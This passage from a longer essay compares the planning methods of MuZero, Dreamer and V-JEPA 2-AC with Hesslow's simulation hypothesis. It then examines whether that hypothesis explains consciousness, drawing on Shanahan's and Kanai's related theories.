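The first turns the board or screen into a latent state. The second simulates a move, and the third gives the probability of choosing each move in that state and estimates how well things will turn out.

MuZero uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts at the present position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. It adds this position, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update the average value of the moves that led there. At every position along the way, the search picks the move with the highest score:

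score = average value + c × probability × √(all visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Here "all visits" is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position. The factor c is about 1.25 and grows slowly as the visits increase. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. The search has tried A 15 times, with an average value of 0.5, and B once, with a value of 0.4. A scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 4 ÷ 16 = 0.75, and B scores 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.9. The search therefore tries B next, although A has a much higher probability and a higher average value.

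In board games, MuZero ran 800 simulations before each move. It then chose a real move at random, with each move's probability proportional to how often the search had tried it. It played as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program whose search used the games' actual rules. In Go, longer searches made MuZero stronger, even at 10 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the searches in its training.

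Search mattered much less in Atari games. Its benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even when it followed its policy without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training. Simulation therefore trains the policy in both designs.

MuZero is now an older design, but it has had many successors. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work on video compression, learning from limited data, and environments that involve chance.

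### Choosing among whole sequences

V-JEPA 2-AC plans a robot arm's movements without a policy. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built it at Meta in two stages, described in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each video and having a network predict the latent description of the missing parts. They then left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The predictor takes the current latent state, the arm's position and an action, and estimates the latent state a quarter of a second later.

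An action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. A person shows the system a picture of the goal, such as the hand above a particular spot on the table, and the encoder turns this into a latent state as well. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions with the smallest

distance = sum of |predicted end state − goal state| over all the numbers in the state

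If each state had only three numbers, a goal of (2, 0, 1) and a predicted end state of (1, 0, 3) would be 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 apart. The real states contain 360,448 numbers each.

The planner draws many random action sequences from bell curves centred on zero. It runs each through the predictor, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and draws new sequences that resemble them. After several rounds, it averages the remaining sequences into one, and the robot carries out only the first action. The robot then takes a new picture with its camera and plans again.

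Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. In three reaching tests, the hand moved closer to its goal position with every action and stopped less than 4 cm away. To get the arms to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, the researchers also had to supply pictures of two intermediate goals, such as the hand gripping the object, and fix the number of steps for each.

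Assran and colleagues also tested whether changing an action changes the prediction, which the Khepera experiments did not test. They kept the scene fixed and varied a single sideways or forward movement. The predicted distance to the goal changed smoothly with the movement and was smallest close to the correct one. The action itself therefore affected the prediction, as Hesslow's third assumption requires.

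### Five conditions

The papers on these systems explain how they work. Whether that amounts to what Hesslow described is a matter of interpretation, so the verdicts below are inferences from the designs and not findings by their designers. His account suggests five conditions:

| Condition | Dreamer 3 and 4 | MuZero | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism that acts also produces the imagined actions | Yes | Partly | Partly |
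| Overt output is withheld | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted states enter the system that handles real input | Yes, after the encoder | Yes, after the encoder | Yes, after the encoder |
| Each predicted state prompts the next action | Yes | Partly | No |
| The simulation occurs while the agent is deciding | No | Yes | Yes |

Dreamer clearly meets the condition that imagined actions come from the same source as real ones, because one policy chooses both. In MuZero, the same prediction function suggests moves at real and imagined positions. But MuZero chooses each real move after a full search, by how often the search visited each option, and it doesn't run such a search at each imagined position. V-JEPA 2-AC could meet the condition on a literal reading, since its planner is the only source of both kinds of action. But the planner starts by sampling actions from the same normal distributions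 whatever the camera shows, so it has no response ready for a familiar situation, as the brain's motor areas do in Hesslow's account.

All three designs withhold their imagined actions. Dreamer's go only to its world model, MuZero makes no move on the board until its search is over, and V-JEPA 2-AC discards everything except the first action of its final plan. This is the easiest condition for a computer to meet, because a program only has to send an action to the world model instead of the game or the robot. Meeting it is therefore the weakest evidence that these systems resemble a brain, which has to stop an action it has already begun to prepare. People who imagine finger movements sometimes fail to stop the movement.

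In each design, predicted states also go to the same components as states computed from real input. Dreamer passes them to the policy, the critic and the memory. MuZero passes them to the prediction function and back to the dynamics function. V-JEPA 2-AC returns them to the predictor, which otherwise receives states computed from camera images, and the planner compares the last predicted state with the goal. All these predicted states bypass the network that first processes the image. This doesn't seem to depart seriously from Hesslow's theory, since people can probably form mental images without the early visual areas.

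The designs differ most in whether a predicted state prompts the next action. Dreamer's policy selects each action in response to the latest imagined state, as in Hesslow's chain. V-JEPA 2-AC samples a whole sequence of actions before it predicts any states, so if the second predicted state showed a cup tipping over, the third action would be the same as if the cup had stayed upright. Only the predicted end state affects which action sequences it samples next.

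MuZero falls between them. The network calculates probabilities and values at each imagined position, and these affect which moves the search considers. But a simulation ends as soon as it reaches a new position, so the position prompts a further move only if a later simulation returns to it. The search then uses a score to choose that move. Hesslow might accept the average value in this score as a stand-in for learned emotion, but his chain has no obvious counterpart to counting visits and favouring moves that the search has neglected.

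MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC both use simulation when choosing their next action. Dreamer 3 trains while it plays, but its rollouts start from earlier situations, so they can't help with its current decision. Dreamer 4 finished practicing in simulation before it played its first real game.

### How serious is Dreamer's "no"?

None of the designs meets all five conditions. MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC simulate at the right time, but choose their imagined actions by methods that Hesslow doesn't describe. Dreamer follows his chain almost exactly, but runs it at the wrong time.

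If the hypothesis is about deliberation, it matters when the simulation happens. At the junction, Hesslow's rat starts to turn left, anticipates the dark box and stops. A rat built like Dreamer would have rehearsed the turn beforehand, and at the junction it would go right without anticipating anything. The two rats could behave identically, so watching them choose would not show when the simulation took place.

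But Hesslow also allowed for rehearsal in which imagined rewards and punishments change later real actions, and this describes Dreamer's training well. The critic's estimate works like the good or bad feeling that a simulated perception evokes, and the policy changes accordingly. Dreamer is therefore a good model of somebody going over past situations and behaving differently afterwards, though a poor model of somebody thinking about what to do next.

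V-JEPA 2-AC has nothing comparable to that feeling. It scores a plan only by how closely the end state matches a picture that a person has supplied. Hesslow's cook would stop at the first simulated touch of heat, but a cook who planned like V-JEPA 2-AC would rate reaching through a flame as highly as reaching around it, provided the hand ended up in the right place and the kitchen looked the same.

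### A separate simulator or a large association

A world model can look like the kind of separate simulator that Hesslow ruled out, because engineers add a network and train it to predict, often before the agent has learned to do anything. On this reading, all three designs break one of his basic requirements.

Rollouts look different if a world model is a larger version of the mechanism in Hesslow's third assumption, anticipation. A link from a perception and a prepared action to the next perception is a prediction, whether it connects a door handle with an open doorway or consists of 300 million adjustable weights. Hesslow accepted this reading in at least one case. In 1990 Ron Chrisley showed how a robot with a simple network could learn what it would sense if it moved in a particular way. He called the result a model of the environment and a cognitive map. Hesslow replied that the principle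 was very similar to anticipation, and that such a map could be derived from a set of predictive associations.

A better way to decide between the readings is to check what the predicting network does when the agent isn't simulating. If the network also helps the agent perceive and act, it is part of the agent's ordinary machinery, but if it is used only for simulation, it is closer to a separate simulator. As in studies of brain damage, one can ask which abilities the agent would lose without the network.

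Dreamer 3 would fail badly without the network that updates its memory. The damage would affect perceiving and acting as well as imagining, because the encoder and the policy both depend on this network at every real step. Dreamer 4 shares even more of its parts. A single large network processes the video and predicts what comes next, and small additional networks derive the action, reward and value from it. In both versions, the world model is part of the system that acts, which favours the idea that it is a large association.

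MuZero, by contrast, uses its dynamics function only to search. After each real move, it computes its latent state again from recent observations. Without the dynamics function, it could still encode the board and follow its policy, and it would still play Atari games well. This is what one would expect if the function were a separate simulator, which Hesslow said the brain does not have.

V-JEPA 2-AC is harder to classify. Its predictor plays no part in perception, so the encoder would work just as well without it. But without the predictor, the robot could not choose any movement, because it can act only by planning. It has no habits to fall back on, as a person who lost their imagination might.

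Assran and colleagues make their own comparison with people, citing theories in which humans learn an internal model of the world that also shapes what they perceive. They argue that predicting the effects of one's actions is essential for planning towards a goal. Hesslow would agree that such prediction is essential but would avoid the word "model".

### Learning what actions do by watching

Hesslow holds that anticipation usually comes from repeated action, but the newer systems learn most of what they predict without acting. V-JEPA 2 was first trained on a million hours of video with no record of motor commands, and only the final 62 hours of training data connect movements with their results.

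Hafner and colleagues tested how much a system can learn by watching. They trained versions of Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but included the players' actions for only some of those hours. They compared the predicted video with the actual video using two standard measures of image similarity. They expressed the results on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them.

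| Video with actions | First measure (PSNR) | Second measure (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |

A hundred hours is about 4% of the video, yet it was nearly enough. The researchers also withheld all the actions for two regions of the game with very different scenery, so the model saw those regions only as video. It still reached 76% and 80% there, so it had evidently learned something general about what the controls do and could apply it in those regions.

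This may help explain how people imagine doing things they have never done. When Hesslow imagined flying an aeroplane, he drew partly on things he had seen on film. Dreamer 4 shows that a learner can get a lot from film if it can connect what it sees to some experience of acting. It doesn't show that people learn this way, and no child has watched a million hours of video. But it suggests that anticipation depends less on practice than Hesslow's account of the door handle implies.

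### Is a latent state a simulated perception?

In Hesslow's hypothesis, simulated perception resembles the activity that real input causes and has the same effect on behaviour. Researchers can check both in a machine. Dreamer's latent state is a list of numbers and doesn't look like a forest, but that alone doesn't rule it out as simulated perception, because the activity of neurons doesn't look like a forest either.

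Dreamer and V-JEPA 2-AC are both trained directly to make predictions that resemble what their encoders produce from real input. At each step, Dreamer's predictor guesses the code before the encoder has used the picture, and training reduces the difference between the guess and the code the encoder then produces. Training stops reducing this difference once it is small enough, so the match is only approximate. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor similarly learns to reproduce the state that the encoder will calculate from the next frame.

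Even if two states match perfectly, both could leave out most of the scene. But *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that Dreamer's training also requires it to reconstruct the picture from its latent state, which forces all the information about the picture through that state. Given five pictures of a maze and a list of actions, Dreamer 3 predicted the next 45 pictures without seeing any of them.

V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't have to reconstruct everything in a scene. Assran and colleagues wanted it to predict how an object moves and ignore the exact position of every leaf on a tree. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from reconstructing everything to predicting what is relevant and predictable. The shift makes the model's states less like a photograph but not obviously less like a mental image, since people who imagine a tree don't usually imagine each leaf.

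MuZero is the exception, because Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require its latent states to match the board, the screen or the state it would calculate from a real observation. They trained it only to predict the right move probabilities, value and reward from imagined positions. Nothing inside the search enforces the rules of the game. MuZero learns not to consider illegal moves because they never occur in its training, and it can continue searching past the end of a game.

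MuZero's states thus have the effects of a perception without any guarantee of resembling one, like the readings the Khepera generated on its blind lap. MuZero's ability to plan without any training for resemblance is much more impressive, because its predicted states have to support good moves in an enormous variety of games, while the Khepera could be dismissed because it had only one task. The predicted states might still resemble those from real positions. Researchers could find out by comparing the state MuZero predicts for a move with the one it calculates from the actual position after that move.

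How much the resemblance matters seems to depend on the design. Dreamer 3 did much worse when Hafner and colleagues stopped image reconstruction from shaping its latent states than when they stopped rewards and values from doing so. Its performance relied mainly on keeping those states close to the images it received. MuZero, however, reached superhuman performance at Go by learning from rewards, values and moves alone. *MuDreamer* describes an attempt to build a version of Dreamer that learns without reconstruction.

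Dreamer and V-JEPA 2-AC are reasonable machine counterparts to Hesslow's second assumption. MuZero, however, plans very well using internal states that its training doesn't require to resemble perceptions. Successful planning alone is therefore no evidence that an animal is simulating perceptions, though MuZero doesn't show which kind of state a brain uses. Those who think the brain plans in an amodal form can fairly cite MuZero as an example of how that might work.

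### Combining the pieces

These designs could meet all five conditions with few additions. Dreamer could pause before acting, use its policy to choose an action, and simulate the consequences in its world model for 16 steps. If the critic estimated a bad outcome, the program would discard the action and use the policy to choose another. This would be close to what Hesslow's rat does at the junction, but it would not address whether such an agent is conscious.

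The extra simulation might not be worth the time. Judging by MuZero, it would help a lot in Go but little in most Atari games, where a trained policy already does well. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the world model is less accurate in Atari games, and a rollout through an inaccurate model can make a good first choice worse. In Minecraft, 16 steps also last less than a second, so a rollout could reveal a lava pit at the agent's feet but would not reach a diamond 20 minutes away. To plan that far ahead, the agent would need actions as large as "going to Paris", or would have to rely on the critic for nearly everything that matters.

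## Whether the hypothesis explains consciousness

An agent that ran Hesslow's whole chain of simulated actions and perceptions before every move might still experience nothing. Philosophers call a state *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as distinct from what the state does. Tasting coffee may make a person reach for the sugar, but there is also something it is like to taste it. Hesslow writes mostly about an *inner world*, his term for experience that does not depend immediately on outside input, and he thinks simulation explains why people have one.

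### The argument and its missing premise

In 2012 Hesslow called an inner world an "unavoidable consequence" of simulation. He gives his reasons very briefly, and they amount to the following steps:

1. Covert actions can produce activity in the sensory areas that resembles the activity of ordinary perception.
2. Anyone in whom this happens can do something that resembles acting and perceiving the results, without any contact with the outside world.
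3. Doing this is having an inner world.
4. So anyone who simulates actions and perceptions has an inner world.

Hesslow doesn't state step 3, but he needs it to reach his conclusion, and its truth depends on what "inner world" means. If the phrase means only brain activity that stands in for acting and perceiving, step 3 is true by definition. The argument then works, but a machine that experiences nothing could also have an inner world. If it means experience, the argument needs the further premise that people experience what they ordinarily perceive, and that simulated perception resembles ordinary perception in whatever respect makes this so.

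Someone looking at a tree will probably grant that they experience it, but a theory of phenomenal consciousness has to explain that experience. An argument that assumes people experience what they see may explain how they can also experience what they imagine, but it doesn't explain why seeing involves experience.

In his slides, Hesslow compares simulated perception to short-circuiting a measuring instrument. He describes a device that displays "I see K" when somebody presses the K key, and that can display the same words if an internal signal replaces the keypress. This shows how a system can produce its usual response without its usual input, but not why doing so would involve conscious experience. Hardly anybody would say that the device experiences the letter K when somebody presses the key, so there is no reason to think it imagines the letter when the signal comes from inside.

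Perceptual activity in people doesn't always come with experience. When a word flashes on a screen for a few hundredths of a second between two patterns, people often report seeing no word, yet it can change how quickly they respond to the next word. People with blindsight, who have lost part of their primary visual cortex, can often point to things in the blind part of their visual field while insisting that they see nothing there. A simulated perception that resembled this kind of activity would guide behaviour without adding to an inner world. Hesslow would have to say which features of ordinary perception a simulation must share, but in 2012 he said only that simulated and ordinary perceptual activity resemble each other.

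### People in a mirror

Hesslow also uses simulation to answer an old puzzle about mental objects. Someone who imagines an elephant seems to see something large and grey, but nothing in their head is large and grey. If the imagined elephant isn't physical, it is hard to say what it could be made of.

Hesslow answers that people can see things that do not exist. They see people in a mirror or on a television, although nobody is inside either, because the light reaching their eyes closely resembles the light from real people. Similarly, one part of the brain can produce patterns in the visual cortex like those normally caused by signals from the eyes. Imagining an elephant therefore requires brain activity like that of seeing one, but it does not require an elephant of any kind to exist.

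The television analogy answers the question about objects well, because it explains why a viewer can see a person who isn't there. But a television needs a viewer, and the analogy takes the viewer's ability to see for granted. Hesslow would say that the brain needs no viewer, because activity in the visual cortex leads to pointing, describing and reaching without one. He and his critics would disagree about whether seeing involves anything beyond producing such responses.

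Hesslow's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers has a similar limit. In 1995 Chalmers posed what he called the hard problem of consciousness, asking, "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?" Hesslow takes "inner life" to include what he means by an inner world, for which he has proposed a mechanism. He concedes that Chalmers means more than this elsewhere, but says that finding the physiological mechanisms behind the inner world is certainly also an important problem of consciousness.

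The simulation hypothesis addresses an important problem that scientists can study. But Chalmers was asking why *any* physical process comes with experience, and simulation is a physical process. Someone who accepts everything Hesslow says about covert actions can still ask why they come with experience, and the hypothesis doesn't make that question easier to answer.

### Three readings

Hesslow's writings on consciousness support at least three readings, which differ a great deal in ambition.

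On the *content reading*, the hypothesis explains what conscious thoughts consist of but leaves open what makes them conscious. For example, it explains why a person who silently answers a question "hears" the word "Wednesday" and then thinks of the bins. The 2012 paper fits this reading best. In it, Hesslow writes that many problems of consciousness are beyond the reach of neuroscience for now, and that simulation offers plausible answers to only "a couple of these problems".

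On the *prerequisite reading*, a creature must be able to simulate in order to be conscious, but may need more than that. Hesslow and Jirenhed support this reading when they say that one can take an inner world to be "a critical feature of consciousness". In a conference paper from the same year, *Must Machines Be Zombies?* (2007), they call an inner world a prerequisite for consciousness in a machine. The zombies in the title are philosophers' imaginary beings that behave just like people but experience nothing.

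Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall proposed a similar list of requirements, which Gamez (2008) describes in *Progress in machine consciousness*. They consider five abilities minimally necessary for consciousness: depicting the world, imagining, attending selectively, planning, and having emotions that evaluate those plans. Imagination is the closest of these to simulated perception, but the list also requires the other four.

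The hypothesis is doubtful if it means that simulation is a prerequisite for all consciousness. People with aphantasia, who report no imagery, are plainly conscious of what they see and feel, and a newborn baby seems able to suffer pain without imagining a course of action. Hesslow could reply that people with aphantasia simulate without noticing it, and that even a baby anticipates the results of its movements. But he would then have to give up the idea that simulation always produces an experience of an inner world. The hypothesis is more plausible if it concerns only the kind of consciousness that lets people think about things that are not in front of them.

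On the *experience reading*, the hypothesis is a theory of phenomenal consciousness. Its clearest support is in *Must Machines Be Zombies?*, where Hesslow and Jirenhed argue that a simple robot, or an extended version of it, has "subjective experience in the same sense as humans". They claim that the extensions would add no new fundamental principle. If so, the principles the simple robot already uses are enough for experience.

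The prerequisite and experience readings conflict unless Hesslow and Jirenhed can explain how to get from the first to the second. Showing that a robot meets one requirement for consciousness doesn't show that it is conscious.

Hesslow doesn't say that he had withdrawn his bold claim of 2007 by 2012. The 2012 paper cites his earlier work with Jirenhed in support of its modest sentence, and in slides from the same year he still says that animals and robots can have inner worlds, provided their "brains" can generate their own input. The two 2007 papers also make claims of different strength. In the journal article, Hesslow and Jirenhed claim only a "prima facie case" for the robot's inner world, and say that easy improvements would make it "intuitively reasonable" to ascribe an inner world to the robot.

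### The robot's alleged inner world

The robot is the simulated Khepera that drove a lap of four corridors guided by its own predictions. Hesslow and Jirenhed's argument applies to it only if its simulated perceptions resemble its ordinary ones and it experiences the ordinary ones.

Ziemke and colleagues found that the readings the robot generated for itself were unlike the real ones, and Gamez describes the activity of its internal units as very different in the two cases. The laps do clearly have the robot's behaviour in common.

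A more accurate robot, such as the e-puck, would reduce this problem but leave open whether the robot experiences a wall or a rod when its sensors are on. The blind lap shows only that internal readings can replace external ones. If the robot experiences nothing on an ordinary lap, a perfect copy of that lap's readings would also give it no experience.

Gamez sorts work on machine consciousness into four kinds: machines that reproduce the behaviour that goes with consciousness in people, models of cognitive characteristics such as imagination or emotion, copies of an architecture that researchers have linked to human consciousness, and machines that would really have phenomenal states. He puts the blind Khepera among the models of cognitive characteristics, and he sees no necessary connection between modelling such a characteristic and having experiences. He argues that a program can model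 fear without being afraid, just as it can model the price of gold without containing any gold.

The comparison with gold is a stronger objection to the robot than to Hesslow's account of people. In his theory, a person who imagines a tree is using their own visual system without its usual input, not running a model of somebody else's vision. If that system produces experiences when its input comes from the eyes, we can reasonably expect it to do so sometimes when the input comes from the frontal lobes. This argument doesn't extend to the Khepera, because we have no comparable grounds for thinking that the robot has experiences when its input comes from its sensors.

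Owen Holland and Rod Goodman, who also worked with the Khepera, were more cautious and did not claim that their robot was conscious. According to Gamez, they had a simulated Khepera store combinations of sensor readings and movements as it drove around. They could then work backwards from this internal model to draw a map of the environment. The map is good evidence of what the stored information is about, but nobody could look at it until Holland and Goodman drew it.

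### Is it merely a causal chain?

In his slides, Hesslow lists two objections to the claim that the robot has an inner world. The first is the question of why the robot's process is not merely a causal chain, and the second is why any internal event should not then count as an inner world.

The complaint about causal chains is weak by itself. If the brain is a physical system, human thought is a causal chain too. Hesslow can fairly keep his comparison with the robot until an objector says what the human chain has that the robot's lacks.

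The objection about internal events is harder to answer. Hesslow can exclude most of them, such as the current in a toaster, because they don't replace anything the system would otherwise sense. But when a car's navigation system loses its satellite signal in a tunnel, it can estimate the car's position from its last known position, speed and direction. The estimate replaces the missing input and leads to the same instructions, such as "turn left in 200 metres". The system generates its own input, as Hesslow requires, yet few people would say that it has an inner world.

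Hesslow's remedy is to imagine a more capable robot, one that responds differently to different inputs and can also respond in many ways to the *same* input. It could steer around an obstacle, describe it in words or draw it, even when the obstacle was only simulated.

These additions help show that the robot's internal state is about an obstacle. The Khepera's readings only changed its wheel speed, whereas a state that can lead to a turn, a sentence or a drawing carries information that many parts of the robot can use. The navigation system is much less flexible in this way, so the extended robot would at least be a better candidate for having an inner world.

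It is much less clear that the additions help with experience. *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness* discusses "sensory mimics", people who behave as if they had a sense that they lack. Sensory mimics are less far-fetched than philosophers' zombies because somebody could nearly build one. A man without a sense of smell could wear a chemical sensor and hear its readings through an earpiece. He could then describe the soup, complain about the drains and draw the flower he was "smelling", without experiencing any smell.

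Hesslow could object that the man does have experiences, since he hears the earpiece, and that he doesn't respond to smells in all the ways other people do, since a smell wouldn't suddenly remind him of his grandmother's kitchen. This is a serious reply because, for Hesslow, seeing or smelling something consists of the many responses it can produce. On that view, giving the robot more responses gives it more of what seeing consists of, and there is no fact about experience beyond these responses.

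But this reply rests on a general theory of mind that many philosophers reject, and simulation plays little part in that theory. If a rich set of responses is enough for experience, a robot with its sensors on would have experiences whether or not it could simulate anything. If such responses are not enough, the robot's ability to describe and draw a simulated obstacle would not show that it has experiences. The extensions meant to defend the robot's inner world therefore rely mostly on flexible responses rather than simulation.

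### "It didn't!"

Near the end of the slides, Hesslow sketches an answer to the missing premise. A person sees a red ball. Seeing it prepares many responses at once, including saying "red" or "ball", kicking, pointing and catching. One response wins, and the person says "ball". Hesslow then asks at what point the person became conscious, and answers that the person did not.

The next slides add anticipation. Each prepared response, even one the person never completes, calls up a simulated perception of its result. The person can report these, for example by saying that they saw the ball and thought about kicking it. If asked whether they saw the ball, they say "Yes". Hesslow calls this "the echo in the brain".

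This is more radical than the 2012 argument, which assumed that ordinary perception comes with experience and that simulation inherits it. Hesslow now suggests that perceiving the ball involves no separate event of becoming conscious, and that what people call their awareness of it is an echo of their own responses. Perception would then depend on simulation for its conscious character.

The proposal could explain why people *say* they are conscious. It might also explain why someone who brakes for a ball can be unsure afterwards whether they noticed it, if the braking left hardly any echo. But the echo consists of simulated perceptions, and Chalmers would ask why there is something it is like to have those. Hesslow must either find something special about the echo or hold that explaining the reports leaves nothing else to explain. Philosophers called illusionists take the second kind of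 position and say that phenomenal consciousness as Chalmers describes it doesn't exist. A few slides aren't enough to tell whether Hesslow would agree with them.

### Shanahan's division of labour

Murray Shanahan, then at Imperial College London, says in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (2006) that the simulation hypothesis may account for the content of conscious thought, but not for what distinguishes conscious from non-conscious brain activity. He turns to global workspace theory to explain that difference, using the theory that the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988.

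In Baars's theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel and compete for access to a global workspace, which broadcasts the winners' information to all the others. According to the theory, broadcast information is conscious and information that stays within one process is not. Shanahan stresses that the workspace need not be a particular place in the brain. He likens it to the infrastructure of a communications network and says it could consist of long nerve fibres between distant areas of the cortex, connections through the thalamus, or both.

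Shanahan combined the two theories in a controller for a simulated Khepera robot with a camera, using almost 40,000 simulated neurons and more than 3 million connections. An inner loop predicted what the robot would see after each possible movement, and each prediction had to win a competition before the workspace broadcast it. The controller gave each proposed movement a *salience*, a number for how strongly it favoured the movement, and vetoed the movement until that number passed a threshold. The salience rose when the predicted sight was one the robot had learned to rate as good, and fell when it was one the robot had learned to rate as bad.

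In one run, the robot stood among a green, a red and a blue cylinder and could see only the green one. Shanahan had trained it to dislike red and like blue. Turning right would reveal the red cylinder and turning left the blue one, but at first the robot favoured the right turn. The controller updated itself about every three-quarters of a second:

| Update | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | Turning right had the highest salience, but the veto held it back |
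| 7 | The workspace broadcast the green cylinder, and separate areas predicted red for a right turn and blue for a left turn |
| 8 | The predicted red cylinder entered the workspace |
| 11–13 | The "punish" neurons became active, and turning left overtook turning right |
| 20 | The predicted blue cylinder entered the workspace, and the "reward" neurons became active |
| 22–23 | The veto ended and the robot turned left |

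This example adds a workspace to Hesslow's rat at the junction. At update 7 the controller had already produced a prediction of the blue cylinder, but the prediction of the red cylinder won the competition. The blue prediction was a simulated perception that the workspace didn't broadcast until later, so under global workspace theory it was an unconscious simulation at update 7. Hesslow's three assumptions provide no way to distinguish the two predictions.

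To check whether a broadcast had succeeded, Shanahan measured the *mutual information* between the workspace and each receiving area. It says how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another:

mutual information = sum of p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is how often states x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time. If they always agree, the two possible combinations each contribute 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 0.5, so the total is 1 bit. If they are unrelated, the total is 0. In Shanahan's controller, the measure peaked while activity was stable. Then came short bursts of instability in which a new pattern took over the workspace. He thinks this hints that conscious processing might come in separate frames instead of a continuous flow.

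Shanahan nevertheless puts "conscious" in quotation marks when he applies it to the robot. He mentions the poverty of its surroundings, internal activity and behaviour. He also used a training script to set up all its associations in advance, so the robot didn't discover what its movements do. He wonders whether people would find it harder to avoid calling a humanoid robot conscious if it had 100,000 cortical regions instead of six, but calls this "pure science fiction".

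His diagnosis of the simulation hypothesis doesn't depend on Baars being right. Someone who thinks that a thought becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as having it could add that mechanism to Hesslow's chain instead. Baars's workspace theory doesn't solve the hard problem either, because a critic can also ask why broadcasting should feel like anything. But it does offer an explanation of why people can report some of what goes on in their brains and not the rest, a question Hesslow leaves open.

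### Simulation without experience

On the experience reading, simulating a perception is enough for experiencing it, so nobody can simulate a perception unconsciously. A single clear case of unconscious simulation would refute this reading.

Hesslow's theory suggests many possible examples of unconscious simulation. If most actions call up their probable consequences in advance, someone who walks to the kitchen while talking on the phone would have to simulate the feel of each step, the turn of the door handle and the changing view, but would usually report only the conversation. The patterns that researchers decoded from the visual cortex of people with aphantasia may be another example, although they don't match the patterns produced by seeing.

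*Pain vs. Propensities* is a fictional conversation with a robot called Hal. Hal runs internal simulations of seeing a chair, sometimes while all its external receptors are off for maintenance, but says that, as far as it can tell, it isn't experiencing the chair. A story can't show that such a robot is possible. But if simulating a sight were obviously the same thing as experiencing it, Hal's description should seem contradictory, and it doesn't.

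A defender of the experience reading could reply that unconscious simulations don't resemble perception closely enough. A signal that merely dampens the response to an expected sound may not be a simulated sound at all. This reply reasonably excludes some cases, but it changes the theory. If simulations that weakly resemble perception are unconscious and those that strongly resemble it are conscious, the strength or kind of activity explains the difference, and the theory has to specify how much is enough.

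Another reply is that people experience the simulations and forget them at once. Drivers often can't remember the last few miles, though they presumably saw the road. Hurlburt's beeper method offers a partial test, because participants report what they were experiencing just before the beep. If people beeped while walking regularly remember imagining the next step, that would support the reply. If they never do, its defenders would have to say that people forget within a fraction of a second, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against that claim.

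Hesslow might reply that an inner world belongs to the whole chain, not to each link. He has suggested that an inner conversation could arise from steps that are each unconscious, much as a wave arises from molecules that aren't waves. A single anticipated footstep would then not be a counterexample. But he would have to explain why a longer chain should produce experience when a shorter one doesn't. Some longer chains may be unconscious too. When rats sleep, neurons in the hippocampus that mark places on a route sometimes fire again in the order of the route. If this also happens in people during deep sleep, it could be a chain without experience, since people who wake from deep sleep often report that nothing was going through their minds. It would count against Hesslow's hypothesis only if sensory areas were also active in the replay.

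An experiment on people with electrodes in the visual areas could address the objection more directly. Volunteers would repeatedly try to imagine a saxophone and report after each attempt whether an image had appeared. Researchers would then take the neurons that respond to a real saxophone and compare their activity on attempts with and without an image. If the neurons fired just as strongly and in the same pattern on both, simulated perception would not be enough for experience. If an image appeared whenever the pattern was strong, the result would be consistent with the experience reading, although the pattern could still depend on activity elsewhere in the brain.

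The content reading is compatible with any of these results, because Hesslow's account of why one thought follows another doesn't have to explain why either is conscious. But on this reading, the inner world is no longer an unavoidable consequence of simulation, at least if "inner world" means experience.

### Generating information

Ryota Kanai, Acer Chang and colleagues proposed a closely related theory in *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* (2019). They suggest that a core function of consciousness is to generate representations of events that may be detached from current sensory input. In their account, animals learn to do this by interacting with their environment, and consciousness evolved when animals became able to run internal simulations.

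They explain the idea with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and the decoder turns a code back into a picture:

picture → encoder → code → decoder → generated picture

Suppose a code has two numbers, one for a circle's size and one for how far right it is. The encoder might turn a picture with thousands of pixels into (3, 7). If another part of the system changes the code to (3, 2), the decoder produces a picture of the same circle farther left, and the system may never have received that picture. Kanai and colleagues compare generating information to what the decoder does, and think that signals from higher to lower brain areas do something similar.

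Kanai and colleagues' theory offers the premise missing from Hesslow's. In their view, the brain generates information not only in imagination but also in ordinary perception, when higher areas predict the activity of lower ones and the senses correct the predictions. Seeing a tree and imagining one would both be conscious because the brain generates information in both cases. Processing that only carries signals inwards from the eyes would not be conscious, which fits evidence that such processing can occur without experience.

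The two theories also differ over action and purpose. In Hesslow's account, covert action drives the chain, whereas Kanai and colleagues emphasise the generated representation, whatever sets it off. They treat consciousness as useful because it allows behaviour that isn't a reflex. In his slides, Hesslow asks what the inner world is for, and his answer seems to be that it inevitably results from simulation, which is what benefits the animal.

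Kanai and colleagues still face the objection from unconscious simulation. If every prediction that travels from higher to lower areas generates information, the brain probably generates a great deal that nobody experiences. Their view would also make Dreamer, which learns to reconstruct images from its latent states, a better candidate for consciousness than MuZero, which has no decoder. It seems odd that a decoder should make that difference, since Dreamer doesn't need it to choose a move. Kanai and colleagues can answer that they have identified what consciousness *does*, and that a system may do the same thing without experience. But then they would have a theory of the function of consciousness that makes no progress on the hard problem.

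### What the lists of theories include

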